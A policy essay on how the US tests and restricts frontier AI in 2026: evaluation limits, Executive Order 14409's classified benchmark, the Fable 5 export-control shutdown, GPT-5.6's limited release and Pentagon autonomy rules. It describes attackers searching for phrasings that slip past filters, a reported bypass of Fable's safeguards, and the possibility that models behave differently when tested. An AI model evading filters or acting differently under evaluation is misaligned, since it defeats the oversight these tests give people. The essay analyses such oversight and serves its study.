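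The nuclear classifier's record of no false alarms also looks weaker in this light. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, and its only mistakes were worrying prompts that it missed. With a 94.8% detection rate, this implies that about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in total. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%, which would mean nearly 4,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics. The mistakes about Middle East news therefore should not have been very surprising.

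Attackers make the problem worse because they search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a filter, testers who try 3,000 random phrasings have a 74% chance of missing all the ones that work. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and post it online for others. The automated system that government testers built against Anthropic's filters imitates this kind of search, which makes it a much more realistic test than a long list of random requests.

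A model can also pass because testers limited the effort put into each attempt. On The Last Ones, they limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A foreign intelligence service could allow far more, or combine the model with better tools. Models may also behave differently when tested. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the model needs another test if the developer later changes it or its filters.

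AI agents are also hard to test because they can behave badly and still produce a good outcome. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Reading every step takes much longer, and Kapoor said there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

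Testing is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a flaw, while thousands of failed attempts only make a flaw less likely. Tests that lead to repairs are useful to governments, but governments should be more cautious about treating a pass as proof that a model is safe to release.

### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

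The US government gave its security agencies a larger role in testing AI models for hacking ability on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring this ability and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

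The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model with alarming skills in biology but ordinary hacking skills. CAISI may still test such a model under its own agreements, but Trump's order created no equivalent process for biological or chemical risks.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can also let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The partners would get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks and hospitals. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

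Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although many news reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give banks early access on 1 October, it would give the government access from 1 September at the earliest, and the public might not get the model until November. The order does not specify how long the trusted partners' head start lasts.

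An earlier draft that Trump never signed allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Thirty days is enough for automated tests, since the two institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release. It leaves little time for an uplift study with human volunteers, and is probably too short for a developer to rebuild its safeguards if the testers find a fundamental flaw.

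The Congressional Research Service identified other weaknesses. Important developers may not take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the order relies on existing budgets. Government systems that hold sensitive details about several companies' models would also be an attractive target for spies.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it, but gave the public no details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", a description the public has no way to check.

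The administration has since relied more on the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under deadlines agreed on 3 December, companies in the White House accord are to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. These auditors will work for the companies, so they cannot replace a tester with access to government secrets.

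### Unequal institutes

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, but published comparisons range from about six to ten times as much, mostly because writers counted different things. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, implying a British figure of roughly $80 million. Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million and the ratio to almost six.

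The claim that Britain's institute has ten times CAISI's funding comes from a Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The memo compares CAISI's mid-2025 funding with £100 million for Britain, which was the British institute's initial funding, not its yearly budget. The best summary for 2026 is that the British institute's budget is eight times CAISI's regular budget, or almost six times what CAISI can actually spend.

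Staff numbers differ less. CNN put CAISI at roughly 30 people, and Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer linked his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

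In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, argued for strengthening CAISI.

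Despite the halt, the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both models are Chinese, so publishing the reports embarrasses no American company. In August members of Congress asked why the safety reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The November draft on uplift gives guidance on methods and does not report how any particular model performed.

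UK AISI has no power to regulate either, but it is closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. In Washington, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

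More money would let CAISI run more tests, but it would not ensure that a president considers the results. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposed between $67 million and $155 million a year for an expanded center with its own secure computers. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and establish the center in law. Legal status would not ensure this either, but it would make it harder for the White House to sideline the center.

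### Secrecy and the NSA's two roles

Testers have good reasons to keep some material secret. Developers can train models on public questions. A published jailbreak helps criminals until the developer fixes it. Questions about nuclear weapons may themselves reveal what a bomb-maker needs to know.

These reasons justify hiding the test items and unfixed flaws, but not everything else. CAISI kept the tasks in PortBench private but published what they measure, how it scores them and how each model did. Readers could see the margins of error and judge whether the comparison was fair. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of skill it tests, the number of trials and the computing power it allows. It might still withhold the exact threshold, since publishing that could help a developer keep a model just below it.

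Secrecy about the framework is harder to defend than secrecy about test questions. The framework describes how companies and agencies deal with one another, so the reasons for hiding test questions don't apply. Secrecy also puts companies excluded from the discussions at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely not seen it in advance.

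Because the benchmark is classified, a developer also cannot check whether a decision about its model is right. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides with a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". Officials are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the process more favorably, as a benchmark against which companies may assess their own models.

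The NSA also sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agencies with the expertise to catch a mistake. If the NSA chose a poor test, it would apply that test to every model, and the results would look consistent. The duty to consult other officials is a weak safeguard, because most of them lack the staff to repeat the measurements.

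As a remedy, the federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But many depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than to resist a company.

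CAISI could check the NSA's tests by repeating a sample of them with its own methods. It already works with the NSA, and CNN reported that some officials consider CAISI the only agency with the right staff for testing frontier models. It would need more people to do this well. It would also need protection from political pressure, because its informal reporting line to the White House would make it hard for CAISI to overrule an agency that the president has just put in charge.

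## Voluntary review and government control over release

A developer can ignore a warning from CAISI or the NSA unless another part of the government has the power to act on it. Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of covered frontier models, gave nobody that power. Ten days after Trump signed the order, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

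### From notice to licensing

A government can take part in a release decision in five ways, listed here from least to most control. Notice means a developer tells the government about a model or an incident, as California's SB 53 requires for serious incidents. Under voluntary review, the developer lets officials test a model and then decides how to respond to the results. Mandatory review without a veto makes the test compulsory, but the developer may still release a model that did badly. Emergency suspension lets the government withdraw a model that has already been released. Licensing requires the government's approval before release.

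| Step | Who decides on release | What happens to a developer that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer | A fine, if the law requires notice |
| Voluntary review | The developer | Nothing |
| Mandatory review without a veto | The developer, after the review | A fine or a ban on release until it takes part |
| Emergency suspension | The developer at first, then the government | Penalties for keeping the model on sale |
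| Licensing | The government | Release is unlawful |

Licensing and emergency suspension differ mainly in who is harmed when officials are slow. A slow licensing agency holds up every new model, including the harmless ones, while a slow agency that can only suspend models leaves dangerous ones on sale. Mandatory review can have either effect, depending on whether a developer may release a model when the testers miss their deadline.

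### When a voluntary scheme stops being voluntary

The best way to judge whether review is voluntary is to compare a firm's position after it declines with its position if the government had never asked. A firm that refuses a CAISI test had a free choice if it loses only the testers' advice, but not if it then loses a permit or an unrelated contract.

A government may have good reason to stop a dangerous model whether or not its developer cooperates, so a restriction that follows a refusal is a punishment only if officials would have treated a cooperative firm with the same model better. The threat of punishment can also be enough to make every firm agree, which leaves no refusals to study. The most convincing evidence that a scheme is voluntary would be a firm that refused to take part and continued to operate as before.

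Review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary on paper, since the order has no penalty for staying out. The legal publication Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required approval without authority from Congress, and that the courts would immediately block any attempt to do so. Within two weeks, the administration was relying on a different law.

### The June 2026 export controls

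Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefence partners. Before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

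Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The requirement exempted lawful permanent residents of the United States but covered Anthropic's other foreign employees.

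Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that cloud customers sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. An American could also pass a model's answers to a foreigner without breaking the rule.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out their accounts three days after the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the flaw gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

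Anthropic later published a comparison to support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that Fable had in one case also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is the most specific public evidence, and officials offered no comparable test, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from the result.

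Other details are harder to establish. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted that a security researcher who had seen Amazon's work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". A single-source report attributed the government's alarm partly to a China-linked group's access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

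Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. A judge ruled for the company in that dispute in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. But the warning came from an Anthropic investor, which makes it less likely that officials invented a pretext.

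Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had brought "significant progress", and "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*). The terms covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable stayed under restriction. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore came back first, which makes sense only if the government cared mostly about who the users were.

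Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. In a post quoted by Gold, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", wording that is hard to reconcile with a policy that does not require approval.

Neither side published a list of conditions, but Anthropic described what it had changed and promised. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also made four commitments:

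- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the government would get earlier access to both the model and its safeguards.
- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how many Commerce had demanded. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations while talks on wider access continued.

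By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had justified the shutdown. Anthropic had also taken part in testing before release, but this did not protect it from the shutdown.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

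OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for late June, but the White House asked it to start with a small group of partners. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reported that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, and that Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' agreement before even a limited launch. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), companies did not know which agency was in charge, since the order to Anthropic had come from Commerce.

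Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's launch announcement of 26 June, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, said the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only notified the government. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which is much closer to licensing. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes his post on X, in which he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

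On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases. The official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The official's account is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's wording about Fable.

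OpenAI never declined, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. But it had just watched Anthropic lose its best products for two weeks, and it defended the limited release as the strongest path to wider availability. It evidently thought a refusal would make the full launch harder. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the arrangement voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. The evidence of coercion is circumstantial but fairly strong for GPT-5.6. It is weaker for the reviews that began in August, because no company is known to have refused one.

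### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but had never used one this broadly.

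The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is relevant to the concern about foreign spies, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a Canadian law office.

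Both grounds require an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who gives secret chip designs to a foreign colleague in California may therefore need a licence. It is much less clear that a model's ordinary users receive any technology, because they send questions to a server and get answers while the weights stay on the server.

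| What might count as the export | Whom a control would cover | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software differently |

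Commerce's past practice favours Anthropic's customers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in the summer of 2026, the department said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, merely potential access to technology is not a "release". In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power, though legislators sometimes confirm powers that an agency already has.

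The government's best reply may be distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. The comparison is good, though it would be weaker if distillation were much cheaper than reconstructing source code.

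Rozenshtein considered a narrower theory, in which a particular answer is controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would cover a working attack plan but not a translated menu. It could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the flaw.

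Legion LegalTech, a startup that builds litigation tools on Anthropic's models and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion filed the case in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing mainly that it exceeded Commerce's legal authority. It also argued that the models' output was "informational material", which a separate sanctions law protects from government control.

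Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, so the court never ruled. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. She is right that the outcome does not prevent Commerce from sending another such letter.

In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. He won rulings that treated code as protected speech, but the government loosened its rules before the appeals finished, and the case never produced a final appellate decision. An agency that can withdraw a restriction before judgment can avoid a final ruling on its legal theory for years.

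The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule on remote use of advanced chips and servers, including through data centres in third countries. The rule does not settle the matter, because renting a chip to train a model is different from querying somebody else's model.

### Delay, lost use and harm avoided

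Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends heavily on what else attackers could use. Hoefer distinguished an incremental-risk approach, in which the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something new, from a capability-based approach, in which a dangerous ability is enough even if other models have it too. Officials may prefer the second approach because it is easier to administer and because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But almost every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive.

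Under the first approach, a suspension is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of losing the model for that time. In a hypothetical example, losing the model costs $20 million a day, and an attacker could do $10 billion more harm with it than with the best alternative. A three-day suspension costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents that harm is above 0.6%. An 18-day suspension, the length of the June shutdown, costs $360 million, so the chance must be above 3.6%.

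On the first evening, officials may have had no idea how large *H* was. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of what they did, which was to stop the possible export first and settle the technical merits later. This approach suits a hosted model because its owner can switch it back on after a suspension, whereas a stolen attack tool may circulate for years.

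This defence weakens with time. Testers could have checked within days whether other public models could do the same things. If they could, *H* was close to zero. UK AISI and CAISI later took only a week to publish their first results on Kimi K3. The public evidence supports a suspension of a few days much better than one of 18 days. Secret evidence, such as proof that foreign spies were using Mythos, could change that judgment.

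The shutdown harmed others besides Anthropic. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that it hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. At a G7 lunch attended by Trump, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would also damage American AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Chinese models were already a practical alternative for many users. They handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, though that figure does not measure the effect of the shutdown.

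Frequent suspensions would undermine any control on release by pushing cautious customers towards open-weight models, which no government can recall. The limited release of GPT-5.6 was much less disruptive, since it lasted about 12 days and some customers had access throughout. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that either intervention prevented, though a successful intervention might leave no visible trace.

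### Proposed replacements

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part, and could not lawfully deploy those models if they did not. The department is a reasonable choice to test for dangers involving nuclear weapons, as the NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests. But the computing threshold has the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act's.

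OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

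The deadline prevents an understaffed agency from blocking a release just because it hasn't finished its evaluation. It also gives companies less reason to want CAISI well staffed, because a missed deadline would let them release a model without an evaluation. A law could reduce this problem by charging developers a fee to fund the testing. The duty to publish is the most valuable part of the plan, because it would let customers and insurers see when a company had released a model against official advice.

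Neither plan would have dealt with the problem of June 2026, because Amazon's researchers found the flaw in a model that had already been tested and was on sale. Reviews before release reduce the number of flaws discovered afterward, but somebody still has to decide what to do about those that are.

Martijn Rasser's proposal does address this. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models and has purpose-built emergency remedies, so that officials no longer have to choose between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The agency would also work towards recognising allies' reviews. Some critics fear that industry would capture it. Rasser replies that something like capture already happened in June, when the government acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another with no trusted process for checking them. This is a good argument for independent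 testers, but it does not show that a new agency would stay independent.

The Center for American Progress also accepts a temporary power to restrict models, but wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Judicial review would matter most if it came quickly. For example, a suspension could lapse after seven days unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it, in a closed hearing if necessary. Under that rule, Commerce could still have acted on the night of 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to explain to a judge why Fable was more dangerous than the models still on sale.

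A judge would also need a standard to apply. Hoefer pointed out that CAISI already tests models, but no published rule links particular findings to particular restrictions. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft part of such a standard, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon method would have scored low on at least the first two measures. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so CAISI should test it against real cases before the government relies on it.

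Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. This makes its complaint about June more credible, since it objected to the procedure and the evidence rather than to government control itself.

### Less intervention or less predictable intervention

Opponents of formal review worry that an administration could misuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that if companies needed White House approval to earn revenue from their models, the White House could extract concessions unrelated to safety. On this view, a government without that power will interfere less.

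The events of June 2026 are a difficult case for that view. The administration had no licensing power over AI and had promised not to create one, yet it ended public access to one company's leading model and delayed another's. Some of the strongest criticism came from advocates of light-touch policy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected the day after the letter that the decision lacked a reasoned and transparent process. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The Foundation for American Innovation thought the administration did not know what a company would have to do to satisfy it.

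The framework that officials finished in August could have fixed this, but they did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Trump's order had not classified the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the trusted partners. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that wanted UK AISI to test a model early would need to know whether such sharing was allowed.

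It is harder to say whether the lack of formal power led to less intervention overall. A licensing law would affect every covered model, while the known interventions in June affected two companies. But a count of official orders leaves out launches that companies limit or postpone for fear of one. The public first learned of the White House's request to OpenAI from press reports about a staff memo, and similar requests may have stayed private. The evidence is also limited to one summer under one administration.

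The evidence on predictability is clearer. A company could plan for a 30-day review with published criteria, but not for a letter that arrived on a Friday evening, gave no details and applied to a product launched three days earlier. A law would probably bring more routine reviews and fewer surprises, which many developers might prefer even if they dislike regulation. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for controls on foreign use, but Commerce could still impose those controls without explaining why unless Congress added standards and deadlines.

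## Rules and testing for military AI

The Pentagon can build autonomous weapons without outside permission. Its main rule on how far people must stay involved is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which it wrote itself. A secretary of defense can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive on autonomy in weapons systems in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon updated it in January 2023, citing changes in technology, its own structure and the security environment. The Pentagon said the core stayed the same, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

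The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A missile that a crew fires at a particular ship is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few miles. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines or any system that isn't a weapon.

Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. To enforce this, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

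Before development, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. They also check that the design limits the damage from failures and hacking, that there is a realistic test plan, and that lawyers have done a first review. Before fielding, they look at the test results, the training and the controls.

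Many weapons don't need this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they protect bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, because an operator could not approve each shot quickly enough. Autonomous jamming of equipment is exempt too. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

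All weapons under the directive, including the exempt ones, need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon's software changes, or machine learning alters how it operates, testers must check again that its safety features work.

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised the aim as making sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. No new version is publicly known as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. But the Pentagon may have revised it quietly. In April, without telling the public, it approved new doctrine on how its forces choose targets, which Bloomberg revealed in June in a report carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting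 Military Targets*).

### Judgment, control and responsibility

Politicians and officials often use five phrases as if they meant the same thing. One is "human judgment", which in the American sense can be exercised well before an attack. According to a 2018 US paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it requires people to take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control the weapon manually.

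A human in the loop approves each attack, while a human on the loop watches the system and can stop it. Human control has no agreed definition, though campaigners for a treaty usually take it to mean that a person understands the weapon, limits where and how long it operates, and can intervene.

"Ultimate human responsibility" is the newest of the phrases. It comes from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Mark Kelly. The bill defines it as an ability that a human has with respect to a weapon. This is better than a rule that only assigns blame, because a commander can be responsible on paper for a system that nobody on duty could have stopped.

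The phrases lead to different answers when applied to two systems. One is a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The other is a language model that ranks targets for an officer, who decides which to attack.

| Phrase | Loitering munition that picks its own targets | Model that ranks targets for an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | Possible, if the commander sets a sensible area, time limit and target type | Possible, if the officer has time and evidence to disagree |
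| Human in the loop | No | Yes |
| Human on the loop | Only while the radio link works | Yes |
| Human control | Depends on the limits and the link | Depends on whether the officer really checks |
| Ultimate human responsibility | Needs a way to supervise and stop it | Needs records and a real chance to refuse |

The second column of answers looks reassuring mainly because the officer formally makes the decision. A rule that requires a human in the loop would ban the munition and allow the model, even if the munition attacked only radar trucks in an empty desert and the model proposed houses in a city as targets.

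The Pentagon's statements about human control of AI are hard to reconcile. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive has never required that. The April doctrine describes a human in the loop as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", though it warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

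### How the directive applies to the two systems

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition over a square ten kilometres wide for 40 minutes, programmed to attack only mobile radars. It selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs the full senior review. None of the defensive exemptions applies, because it searches for targets instead of protecting something.

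The officer exercises judgment by choosing the square, the time limit and the target type. Those choices are good only if the officer knows what else is in the square and how often the munition mistakes other vehicles for radars. A shorter flight leaves less time for a school bus to drive into the square. A version that attacked only targets an operator picked on a screen would be exempt from senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon, but a version with both modes would not.

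The ranking model is harder to classify. It uses intelligence reports and intercepted messages to produce a list of 50 possible targets, each with a short explanation. An officer chooses from the list, and a crew fires ordinary guided missiles. Because the model doesn't fire anything, the Pentagon could decide that it isn't a weapon and that the directive doesn't apply. Even if lawyers counted it as part of the missile system, the directive's definition of "semi-autonomous" allows software to find, flag and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them. Senior officials wouldn't have to review the model in either case.

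The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the officer, and the military has general rules on testing software. But the munition gets special attention that the model does not, even though the model may influence hundreds of strikes and the munition may destroy only one truck.

Several proposals would address this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would set design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. But it still applies to "weapon systems", so its reach would depend on how officials read that term. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, avoids this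 problem by listing intelligence support for lethal targeting as a high-consequence use of AI, whether or not the software is part of a weapon.

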